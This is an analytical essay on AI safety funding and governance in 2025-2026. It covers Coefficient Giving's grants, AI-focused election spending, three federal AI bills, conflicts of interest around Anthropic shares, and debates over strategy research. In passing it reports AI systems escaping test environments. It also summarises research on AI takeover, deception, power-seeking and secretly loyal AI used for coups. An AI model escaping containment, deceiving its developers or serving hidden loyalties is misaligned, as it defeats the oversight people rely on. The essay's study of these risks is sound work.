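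In July Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney as its first managing director of public policy. He oversees its grants on US AI policy, its relations with government and a fund that promotes economic growth. Muehlhauser had helped recruit him and renamed his own team "AI Governance and International Policy". Coefficient Giving planned for Watney to eventually take over all US AI policy grants, according to its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). He began by hiring grantmakers, operators and "policy entrepreneurs".

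Watney came from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank he had co-founded to speed up scientific and industrial progress. Coefficient Giving had supported it from early on. He had previously worked at the Progressive Policy Institute and at two organisations that favour free markets, the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center. He wanted philanthropy to make sure there were "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" when officials needed them, an approach close to the one implied by John Kingdon's account of policy windows. His background may also help with Republicans, whom the 2023 executive order had put off.

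The appointment weakens a defence Muehlhauser made in 2024, when he told critics that his colleagues spent almost no time advocating specific policies. A funder can have a government relations department without lobbying for a particular bill, but having one makes it harder for the funder to present itself as only a source of grants.

In September, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invited founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives and take on problems "that no one owns". The funder particularly hoped to attract staff of leading AI companies, and thought many of them could achieve more by starting their own projects. It had also simplified its approvals, so that a typical grant needed active agreement from only one person besides the grantmaker who had investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for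 him to set up an institute for AI safety research.

### What the billion dollars covers

The largest published figures leave out most policy work. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of the funder's work on both subjects gave yearly totals for technical AI safety, security and field-building. The table compares these totals with other funders' statements about their own giving.

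| Funder | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million in 2024; $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million in 2025 | Money it directed, mainly by advising other donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20 million to $40 million planned for 2026 | All its grants, most of them for AI risk |
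| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion planned for 2026 | Every cause it supports, including medical research |

These rows can't be added together reliably, because Longview recommends grants to people who may also give through other funds, and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has several aims besides making AI safer. A commitment may also cover several years. Coefficient Giving counted more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The Resolution grant was Coefficient Giving's largest ever for AI safety. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

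It gave two reasons for the hurry. Many experts now expected transformative AI sooner than they had before, perhaps within a few years. It also anticipated a wave of new donors and wanted to give organisations time to grow large enough to use the new money well. It still expected to refuse many good proposals.

The governance share is harder to find. Coefficient Giving's public grant pages list 226 AI safety grants for 2025, worth about $400 million. The $49 million left after subtracting the $351 million isn't the governance budget, because the public pages omit some grants and nobody outside the funder knows their total. The funder may also publish a grant long after committing the money, and its field-building grants train people for jobs in policy as well as in laboratories.

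Public records can show that a policy group received a particular grant. Adding up these grants gives a minimum for governance's share of funding, and the true share could be much higher. The undercount may be largest for the most political work, because groups that fear attacks from politicians have a reason to prefer unpublished grants.

Governance may well have received more money in 2026 but a smaller share of AI funding. Commitments to the technical portfolio were on course to almost triple, so governance grants would have had to grow as fast to keep their share. In May, Muehlhauser had expected Good Ventures to give about $1 billion for all AI work that year. By September, the technical portfolio alone was likely to exceed that. Most of the money the funder described in detail went to laboratories and mathematicians, so the $1 billion figure does not show a turn to policy.

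### Money for elections

AI safety groups and individual donors also began spending heavily on candidates. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that they had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races by mid-October. A former colleague of Jason Green-Lowe had guessed that direct advocacy received $20 million a year, less than half that amount, although the election figure covers a whole campaign cycle.

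American law treats election spending differently from charitable policy work. A charity can lobby for a bill within the limits described earlier, but it can't support or oppose a candidate at all, and neither can a private foundation such as Good Ventures. A 501(c)(4) group may campaign if that isn't its main activity. A super PAC, a type of political committee, can raise unlimited sums from people, companies and unions and spend them on advertising for or against candidates. It must disclose its donors and can't coordinate with a campaign or give money to one. Donations to 501(c)(4) groups and super PACs aren't tax-deductible.

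A policy grant might pay a lawyer for a year to work out who must report an incident and when. Election money pays mostly for advertisements, and helps determine whether the people in office are interested in the lawyer's work.

Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, put spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by 6 November. Groups that favoured regulation spent $44.4 million of it, and groups close to the industry $27.9 million. Her total for the safety side overlaps with Curi's, so adding them would count much of the money twice. She also divided that side in two:

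- **The Public First network** backed candidates of both parties who favoured binding rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to its non-profit arm, and the company's chief executive and researchers gave to its super PACs.
- **Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together** attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry. Their supporters included technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

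The main opponent was Leading the Future, whose largest donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and the family of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted one federal law to replace state laws. Curi reported that Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff revolted. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor who gave to the other side, started donating because of Leading the Future. He had watched the crypto industry spend heavily in 2024 and didn't want candidates to be afraid to discuss AI.

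Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that supported AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Some of the safety side's election money thus came from the head of a company the rules would cover. Curi mentions Coefficient Giving as a long-standing funder of AI safety groups, but funding those groups isn't the same as paying for campaigns.

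The results looked excellent for the safety side, but it is hard to say how much its spending affected them. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed ten politicians, and all ten lost, but nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The Public First network, which spent on both parties, did well with its Democrats and badly with its Republicans, as one would expect if the national swing decided most of the races. Its winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will represent San Francisco in Congress.

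Campaigning could also make policy work harder. Michael Aird's greatest worry in 2023 was that AI risk would become one party's issue. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that Republican leaders were on the wrong side of public opinion and that Democrats should take up the subject boldly. That strategy may hurt a think tank that needs meetings with Republican staff, even though the think tank could not legally have taken part in the campaign.

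### Three federal bills

By December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most advanced AI models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Backers | Distinctive powers | Status on 5 December 2026 |
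|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Relies on independent verifiers; no binding federal safety standards | Proposed, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Announced 3 December, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions; limits on the pace of development | Discussion draft released 2 December |

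The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let CAISI, a government centre for testing AI, limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities or the resources used to build them. CAISI could also require a set degree of human control, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues objected mainly to the timetable. The Commerce Secretary could halt dangerous models almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

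All three bills will lapse if they haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next one, with Democrats in the majority. The executive branch's AI task force has already told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, Hashim and colleagues reported.

Much of this resembles what people in AI governance had been proposing for years, including Muehlhauser's 2023 list and the Center for AI Policy's plan for a regulator in the Commerce Department. But resemblance is weak evidence that the donors deserve credit, just as it was weak evidence when Senator Ted Cruz used it against RAND.

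It is still unclear whether donor-funded groups helped write the bills. When the three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, Beyer said they were taking advice from "experts and safety leaders" but named none, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Targeted News Service's repost of Beyer's release gives the date of the full draft but doesn't name its drafters. Outside groups may have contributed, as they did in California. Nathan Calvin openly described his group's part in SB 1047, but the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have not given a comparable account so far.

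The FRONTIER Act comes closer to a usable test because it has an earlier and a later version. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Trahan introduced the earlier version in July as H.R. 9925. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed it.

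On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. Several signatories, including ARI, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, had received money from the donors in this field. Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws alone, as the groups had wished, but it still has no binding federal standards, which they had called a minimum.

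The groups got part of what they wanted from Trahan, and the letter may have helped. But it was addressed to the Senate, and Trahan sits in the House. She also had other reasons for the change. AI systems had escaped their test environments over the summer, which alarmed the public, and as a Democrat defending state laws, she had little to lose once Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor. Unless Trahan or her staff explain the change, nobody can say how much the letter contributed.

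Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill. Politico published a leaked copy in October. Hashim (2026) then argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Many AI safety advocates also criticised the bill.

### Anthropic shares and the independence of grantees

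That disagreement matters because critics had argued throughout September that the advocates and the company were on the same side. In 2023, Politico had raised the issue of Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. By 2026 the stake was worth far more, and the accusation had grown as well.

Bass (2026), a commentator who called for a congressional investigation, valued Good Ventures' Anthropic shares at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. By his account, they made up most of the foundation's portfolio. He traced money from the foundation to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and to the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI. He argued that neither could judge Anthropic or the dangers of AI independently, because both would suffer if the company failed. He also argued that articles about the dangers created demand for evaluators,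 and that a richer Anthropic paid for more articles and more evaluators. Three days later, Crozier (2026) made a similar accusation in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

Part of this is exaggerated. Bass called the evaluator "on Anthropic's payroll", but in his own account the money comes from a foundation that owns shares in the company, and Anthropic doesn't decide who receives it. He also gave no example of an evaluation that METR had softened. But his argument about incentives doesn't depend on one. If most of a funder's wealth is in one company, its grantees have some interest in that company's success, even if nobody mentions it.

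In 2023, Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. That addresses the complaint that he was seeking rules that would make him richer, but not Bass's objection, which was to a foundation being heavily invested in Anthropic.

Muehlhauser gave a better reply in 2024, when he said that some grantees proposed rules nearly every leading AI company opposed. More evidence for this emerged in 2026. The groups that signed the September letter wanted binding standards and wrote that AI companies could not be trusted to set the rules. On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's initial public offering, the Center for AI Safety signed a public statement against the company. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accused Anthropic of a "reckless attempt" to build AI that improves itself. The center had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, but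 it is unlikely to have chosen that moment if it wanted to protect its donor's investment.

One group's outspokenness doesn't show that the others feel free to criticize. A small charity that depends on a single grant has more to lose than the Center for AI Safety, and outsiders never see the criticism that a cautious director decides not to publish. The charge of dependence also fits the Public First network much better than METR, because Anthropic gave the network $40 million directly.

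Funders could reduce the problem without giving up the money. Good Ventures could sell shares and diversify its investments. It could also commit to multi-year grants, so that grantees' salaries don't depend on this year's share price. Evaluators could list their funders alongside each report on a company.

### After the share sale

Anthropic offered its shares to the public in November, which lets early investors and employees sell their shares, usually after a waiting period. In September, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, had predicted that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). His projection covers giving to all causes and depends on OpenAI going public as well. If AI governance received 1 per cent of that money, it would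 get $400 million a year.

The new money would be volatile. Stan warned that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Based on Bass's estimate, Good Ventures would lose about $3.9 billion if Anthropic's share price halved, equal to nearly four years of technical AI grants at the 2026 rate. Scrutiny might then shrink when a struggling company had the most reason to cut corners on safety.

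The sale may also change the balance between research, policy and politics, because the new donors will be individuals. Good Ventures can't pay for campaigns, but an Anthropic engineer who sells shares can give the proceeds to a think tank, a lobbying group or a super PAC. AI company employees had already given to candidates in 2026, and Hashim and colleagues expect far more spending on AI in the 2028 election than in the midterms. Research will have to compete for donations with causes that have a result by a known date, such as election campaigns.

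## Whether foundational research was weakened

Some people in AI governance think foundational research was losing the competition for money and people long before the Anthropic share sale. Their complaints are that researchers never settled which intermediate goals would do good, that policy deadlines favor short papers officials can use at once, that able researchers leave for policy jobs, and that early laws may entrench mistaken ideas. Few people make all four complaints, and some who make one reject another.

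### Missing strategic clarity

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, wrote about the unsettled goals in 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said the field lacked strategic clarity, meaning a detailed model of the technology and the politics that people could use to work out what to do next. He distinguished this from strategic consensus, where almost everyone shares one model, and from strategic coherence, where different groups' projects at least don't badly damage each other.

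Maas was not sure that the field needed consensus. One group might seek a treaty with China while another wants the United States to keep its lead in chips. Each could have a clear plan, and a donor who didn't know which was right might fund both. But new export controls could end the treaty talks, so the two plans would not form a coherent strategy. Maas thought people needed at least one clear model before they could discuss such trade-offs. Earlier research had supplied plenty of material, but no large part of the field had accepted any one model.

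Rethink Priorities' survey that autumn supports Maas. When funders turned to policy in 2023, they had a list of popular goals but no shared account of how they fitted together.

*The Missing Piece*, a later appeal for a "grand strategy" for AI, makes the same complaint about the years since. It describes tactical progress everywhere but the same strategic gaps as before. For example, it says researchers celebrated better ways to see inside AI models while capabilities pulled further ahead of governance. It calls for a plan for what each of many actors should do in each situation they might face, and seeks donors to fund 12 months of full-time work on it.

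Their diagnosis is easier to accept than their remedy. They pointed out that specialists cannot agree on whether to speed up or slow down AI development, which makes those specialists unlikely to adopt one plan. Maas's aim of coherence is more modest, and a donor could pursue it by checking whether any of its grantees are working against each other.

### Short papers and policy jobs

Muehlhauser gave the best-known argument against short papers, also in 2022. He had come to think that one-off papers of fewer than 100 pages typically add little to strategic understanding, even when the research is good. They may help with tactics, but they aren't thorough enough to persuade sceptics or support later work. He learned more from projects that took one to five years of full-time effort.

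One of Muehlhauser's examples was Saif Khan's series of papers for CSET on the computer chip supply chain. After the first five, Muehlhauser couldn't tell whether Khan was making strategic progress. By about the eighth, roughly two years in, he could see that Khan had examined most of the important premises and objections and had a strong case for a particular set of policies.

A reader thought this example proved the opposite, because Khan had published short pieces, let others criticise them and then written the long report, which is how most research works. Muehlhauser accepted that small pieces can add up, but said this almost never happened when different authors built on each other's minimal papers, because each new author lacked the previous author's context.

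Length probably matters less than he suggested. Open Philanthropy's reports on when transformative AI might arrive came to about 355,000 words, or nearly 1,200 pages at the 300 words a page he used. But his examples of good work also included a report on power-seeking AI of about 27,000 words, or 90 pages. In each project, the same people stayed with one question for a long time.

Policy work makes it difficult to stay on one subject. A senator's office may want a memo before a hearing that week, and an agency may give the public 30 days to answer its questions. Someone who spends two years meeting such requests could write 20 useful papers without any of them building on the one before. Khan's case shows that a policy institute can avoid this. CSET's purpose was to advise officials, but it let him keep working on chips.

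Writing for officials can also distort researchers' choice of subject. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, argued in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that the neglected dangers are those that company leaders and officials have trouble understanding. Leaders will probably hold back a system with an obvious fault, but they may release one whose fault they don't grasp. Dai suspected that work on the obvious problems might even do net harm, and researchers who depend on officials' interest will tend to choose those problems. But Dai suggested starting by making the obscure problems easier to understand, which is hard to do without talking to the people who don't understand them.

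The complaint about jobs depends on how scarce good strategists are. Sam Clarke guessed that about 60 people worked in the whole long-term field in early 2022, so losing even five strategists would have hurt it. *Good research takes are not sufficient for good strategic takes* explains why they would be hard to replace. People who run experiments soon find out when they are wrong, but someone with a bad opinion about strategy may never see enough evidence to correct it, and fewer people can do well without such feedback.

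Moving to a policy organisation doesn't always mean giving up research. Holden Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he said he would study which AI abilities might raise the risk of a global catastrophe, how to detect them early and how to handle them safely. In 2016, he had wanted institutions with policy expertise to do much the same work.

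### Laws that last longer than the ideas behind them

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned about mistaken laws in a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston. He said that hits-based giving suited the movement when it was small, but that once its members influence national laws, a large effect may be harmful.

He compared AI safety with environmentalism, which he blamed for blocking nuclear power and for laws that now slow clean energy construction. AI safety campaigners might make similar mistakes. Limits on open models could hold up research into how models work. Central control over AI could make it easier for an AI system, or a few people, to take over. A badly written law could stop companies from using new safety techniques.

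Ngo told the audience to discount his claims by about a fifth, and later said that some of his arguments had been sloppy. He described ways in which AI laws could backfire but didn't show that any law had done so. The compute thresholds are a smaller but better documented example. A year before California adopted a fixed threshold, Sara Hooker had explained why such thresholds would go out of date. The warning was available, but legislators lacked a better measure that was as easy to apply, and finding one is a research problem.

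### Ngo's doubts about the field's concepts

Ngo doesn't think more strategy research of the usual kind would help. In an online exchange around the end of 2025, he argued that many of the field's concepts were too vague to support it. One is "lock-in", the idea that some set of values might permanently rule the future. Asked whether that will happen, he mostly expected an outcome so odd that neither "yes" nor "no" would be a good answer. He had the same doubts about "alignment", and about "human power grabs", because it may be unclear how much of the responsibility for a power grab lies with the people and how much with their AI systems.

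In his view, other concepts are clear but arbitrary. He compared Google DeepMind's "levels of AGI", a scale for rating how general and capable AI systems are, to personality tests. Testers can easily score people on a dozen scales and still learn nothing about how they think.

Ngo contrasted this with physics, where Einstein changed what physicists meant by space and time but nearly all of Newton's practical results survived. In AI strategy, a single new consideration can turn a good plan into a bad one. He said that people who meant to make AI safer may have sped up its development, and that hardly anyone was working out how to avoid similar mistakes. He wanted researchers to attempt the sort of work that produced probability theory or founded new sciences.

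Ngo's own giving followed from this. In *ricraz's shortform*, a collection of notes under his username, he listed about $460,000 of donations, $360,000 of it his own money. He was proudest of backing researchers whose ideas he knew well from long discussions, and was interested in almost none of the governance work that others in the community were funding. A donor who agreed with him would not return to the kind of grants made in 2017, and might stop funding many strategy papers as well as the policy briefs.

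The commenter who debated with him thought that finding a problem and solving it were different tasks. Solving alignment may well need new concepts, but anyone can explain the danger of an AI takeover in ordinary words, by saying that the systems will be much cleverer than people and have different goals. Separating takeovers by AI from takeovers by people using AI is also useful, because some safeguards work against only one of them. Someone might need a deep theory to be 90 per cent sure of catastrophe, but a much lower probability is enough to justify action.

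Ngo replied that being easy to state proves little about an idea, since evolutionary fitness can also be stated in one sentence. He cared whether a set of linked concepts produced good explanations and predictions.

The commenter's distinction works well for measures such as whistleblower protection, which are useful under almost any definition of alignment. It works less well for a treaty banning AI systems that could escape human control, because inspectors would have to know which systems those were. Policy work sometimes exposes such gaps faster than philosophy does. California's SB 53, for example, had to define loss of control of a model, and its definition usually requires a death or injury, which is still much narrower than the concept itself.

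### Is politics too chaotic to study?

The same commenter also replied to Ngo that past work on AI governance may have had unpredictable effects because politics is chaotic, not because researchers had poor concepts. If so, strategy research alone couldn't remove the uncertainty about whether such work helps or harms. Removing it might require something like running many simulations of whole societies.

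Ngo answered that the planets' movements also looked arbitrary until Kepler found the laws behind them, and that the easiest way to simulate something is to have a good theory of it. The commenter replied that some things really are chaotic, but agreed it was unclear how much of politics was chaotic.

The comparison with Kepler is too favorable to the researchers because politicians, unlike planets, change their behavior in response to predictions. But parts of politics are predictable without a grand theory. For example, Michael Aird warned about partisanship months before the 2023 executive order, which, according to Jason Green-Lowe, put Republicans off.

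Muehlhauser's uncertain $1 million grant, worth 20 units as it stood and 40 after a conclusive study, helps to show what is at stake. Suppose politics is so chaotic that the study has only a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. The expected value is then

0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 20 = 21 units.

A gain of one unit would not justify delaying the grant. But if the same answer applied to 100 such grants, the total gain would be 100 units, as much as five more grants would produce, and the study would be worth up to $5 million. So the more donors spend on policies that share an untested assumption, the more it is worth paying to test it, even if the research will probably fail. The study could run while the policy work continued, although only grants made after it finished would benefit.

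### What practice teaches, and the cost of waiting

People who defend the turn to policy also say that foundational researchers lacked facts. One critic of early AI strategy argued by analogy that if ten clever outsiders tried to list every possible explanation of how the medical establishment works, someone with years of experience in it could refute much of the list in minutes. If AI strategy depends on how large institutions behave, it may need people who have worked in them more than it needs conceptual analysis.

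Green-Lowe's lobbyists learned in this way that the institute they had considered as a possible regulator didn't want to enforce anything. From experience, a former official can predict how the Commerce Department will treat a reporting rule next year, but she has no experience of a world in which AI systems do most of the department's work. Foundational research was meant to prepare for something like that.

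The strongest argument for shifting to policy work in 2023 was that the opportunity to influence policy would not last. One participant in the debate thought applied work had become more valuable over the previous year because officials wanted policies that were ready to use. Strategy was also slightly clearer by then, thanks to Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. But on many of the most important questions, the field still had only one report, and its answer was extremely uncertain.

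This justifies hiring people in 2023 to draft policies, but not leaving each of those questions with only one report for years afterwards, when donors had far more money to spend.

### Signs of decline

Several well-known sources of foundational research have closed or changed, but not all of them moved from research to policy. The Future of Humanity Institute shut in 2024 after years of trouble with its university, while Rethink Priorities' team became a policy institute.

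Open Philanthropy's own research team is harder to classify. Joe Carlsmith joined the funder at the beginning of 2019, when it was setting up a "worldview investigations" team to examine the beliefs behind its choice of causes. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he listed what the team had produced:

- **When transformative AI might arrive:** Cotra's forecast, Carlsmith's study of how much computation the brain performs, and Davidson's estimate from the history of other research efforts
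- **How fast it might then improve:** Davidson's model based on computing power
- **What it might do to the economy:** Davidson's report on explosive growth and David Roodman's on the long-run path of world output
- **How it might cause a catastrophe:** Carlsmith's work on AI systems that seek power or deceive their developers, Cotra's on AI takeover, and work by Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, with Rose Hadshar, on coups

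Few groups did more to answer the questions donors had been asking since 2015. Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. Dai was unhappy about the move because he wanted philosophers to work on the problems that nobody else could see.

In February 2026, Coefficient Giving also announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which had just invited proposals for AI tools that improve forecasts and reasoning. It had planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on these tools but now expected to support fewer projects. This is weak evidence about AI governance, because Coefficient Giving expected most of the projects to serve other purposes too.

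The closure of open applications for governance grants a month earlier probably matters more, because they had covered what Coefficient Giving called strategic analysis and threat modelling. Staff who recruit founders to fill known gaps will struggle to do so for research that is meant to work out which questions to ask.

### Where research grew

Maas's literature review, *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), is the best overview of what researchers had written by the first year of the policy boom. He sorted the field into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies who could do something about it and how, and work that recommends policies. Most research belonged to the first group, which includes forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, models of how it might cause harm and lessons from earlier technologies. There was less organised literature on concrete proposals.

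Maas's review doesn't support the idea that foundational research had disappeared by 2023. It fits better with Green-Lowe's complaint that people had written too much about the problem and too little about what to enact. But Maas counted everything written up to then, including work on other technologies, so his review can't show whether researchers were producing more or less each year.

Open Philanthropy was still funding this kind of work in 2023. It ran an essay contest for new arguments about when transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. It reported receiving 135 entries and awarding first prizes of $50,000. Separately, it gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a report on a forecasting tournament about existential risks.

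The most ambitious new research was *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and five co-authors published in January 2025. It describes how people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. The paper argues that governments and companies serve people reasonably well partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems gradually take over those roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people. Making each AI system obey its owner would not solve this, because the owners would still be competing with each other. Ngo later funded ACS, Kulveit's research group.

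*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four others published in April, is a month-by-month scenario in which an American company automates AI research and progress speeds up sharply. The story has two endings. In one, the company races ahead and loses control of its AI. In the other, it slows down and keeps control, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before, and his group was a non-profit. The scenario dates its predictions, so readers can check them against events, which is rare in this field.

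Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, comes closest to replacing the lost institutes. In their work on coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued that people who want to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse to help. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove that obstacle, especially if someone had secretly trained the systems to be loyal to one person. This research began around Open Philanthropy, and Carlsmith listed it among his team's achievements there. It is now based at Forethought, which also lists it among its own achievements in *Donate*.

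Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) describes research plans for 2026 that would have been familiar to donors a decade earlier. The topics include how much moral diversity a good future needs, whether liberal democracy is enough to reach one, and how to govern activity in space. Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving had both assessed Forethought and were recommending it to donors.

Forethought is also moving towards application. It has advised AI companies on how their models should behave, planned to work with them on safeguards against secret loyalties, and wanted to pass its ideas on military command to better-placed organisations. In Clarke's terms, one small team moved from strategy to tactics on the same subject within about a year, which is roughly what the early donors had hoped strategy research would lead to.

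It is still a small organisation. Its basic budget for 2026 was $4.1 million for about 13 staff, and a larger budget was $5.1 million for about 16. Each additional person would therefore cost around $320,000. In late 2025 it had enough money to operate at the smaller size until mid-December 2026.

### The Epoch AI grant

Far more money went to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and tests what models can do. Coefficient Giving reported in 2026 that Catherine Brewer and Muehlhauser had recommended a renewal of $68 million over three years. The grant is one of the largest for research in the field, and it came from a team best known for funding policy. Epoch will roughly triple its capacity, expand its testing and data work, and study the economics of AI.

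Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the dates and amounts of the larger donations Epoch AI has received. The table totals those from Coefficient Giving, including those made under its former name, Open Philanthropy.

| Year | From Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.96 million |
| 2023 | $7.11 million |
| 2024 | $4.13 million |
| 2025 | $8.57 million |
| 2026, to October | $26.07 million |

The 2026 total includes $22.7 million in October. This is probably the first year's funding from the renewal, since it is almost exactly a third of $68 million. It is about five and a half times Forethought's basic budget.

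Whether Epoch's work counts as foundational research depends on which half of the definition one uses. Epoch studies how AI is developing, and officials and forecasters use its figures. It has advised the EU's AI Office and the British government, but it doesn't lobby or recommend policies, and it takes no position on whether AI progress is good. If a legislator asks about a compute threshold, Epoch might estimate how many developers it would cover and leave others to judge whether covering them would make the world safer.

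Maas and Ngo worried mainly about that second question. Better data will help people answer it, much as Cotra used measurements of computing power in her forecast. But a donor can't learn from data on chips and test scores whether an international treaty is a better aim than an American lead.

Epoch has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and it invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares. It discloses these interests publicly and says it prefers partners who leave it full editorial control.

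### Research that moved out of sight

Some foundational research may have moved to places that publish less. Maas estimated that his review captured at best about 70 per cent of the work on many of its subjects, because much of the important material was unpublished. A few years earlier, people outside the main institutes had already complained that much of the discussion took place in shared documents at the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI. The number of public papers is therefore an unreliable measure of how much research was done.

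AI companies now employ several people who used to do this work in public or for a donor. They can see unreleased models and may influence important decisions directly, but their employers have commercial reasons to keep some of what they learn private. Miles Brundage, a senior researcher, left OpenAI in 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He planned to work on subjects including forecasts of AI progress and the field's "grand strategy".

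Government institutes that test AI models hire from the same small group of specialists, and may have to keep some results secret for security reasons. No published count shows how many of their staff work on long-term strategy. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser included the international network of these institutes among the field's most concrete achievements, along with chip export controls and companies' safety policies. He credited dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly out of public view, and said many of them had been influenced long before by writing about AI risk. If he is right, some of the benefit of early research came from the careers it inspired, as Allan Dafoe had predicted. In that case, donors who cut funding for such writing now might not notice the loss for a decade.

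Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, does strategy research itself. In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team there to work out what the funder should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. This is strategy research, even if it results in grants. The team also funds projects. Ben Goldhaber joined it as a programme officer in April 2026 to concentrate on how AI companies govern themselves, according to Coefficient Giving's staff profile.

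A team inside a funder can act on its conclusions immediately but has less reason to publish them. The worldview investigations team wrote long public reports, and outsiders found errors in them and built on the rest. When a funder keeps its strategy private, grantees can infer it only from what gets funded, and a mistaken assumption may shape hundreds of millions of dollars in grants before outsiders can object.

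Some people would postpone much of this research. One commenter wondered whether Forethought should do strategy at all, or concentrate on making sure that future AI systems can safely take it over. Waiting could save years of human effort on questions that better tools might answer quickly. But people still have to decide now which questions to hand over, how to check the answers, and what to do until the tools are good enough.

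### Share, amount and quality in the record

Nobody has measured whether foundational research now gets a smaller share of AI governance money. Its share has probably fallen since 2020, because policy institutes, fellowships and advocacy groups have grown. Green-Lowe's count can't be used to check this because he put policy analysts and strategists in the same category. Some recent figures don't fit a decline. Epoch received nearly twice as much in October 2026 alone as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's largest recorded grant, which covered two years.

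A fall in the total amount is less plausible, at least for research on how AI is developing. Coefficient Giving's yearly support for Epoch rose more than thirteenfold between 2022 and 2026. Research on which goals to pursue lost the Future of Humanity Institute. The visible work in that area now consists of Forethought, with a few million dollars, some smaller groups, and whatever work companies and funders do internally. Without earlier totals for all of these, nobody can say whether that part grew or shrank.

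The supply of researchers may have improved. In 2021 Muehlhauser had more money than suitable people to fund. Four years later Forethought's head wrote in *Forethought has room for more funding* that it might soon have more good candidates than it could afford to hire. This claim comes from an appeal for donations, and one group's applicants may not represent the whole field. But Forethought was asking for money because it had found people, and it would have had little reason to invent strong candidates when it was about to hire some of them.

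There is no comparable evidence on quality. Research in 2025 produced at least two ideas, gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups, that people in the field now treat as serious risks in their own right. That suggests original work was still possible, but it doesn't show that the average paper was as good as before. Forecasts would be easier to judge than advice about goals, because nobody yet knows which goals would have led to a good outcome.
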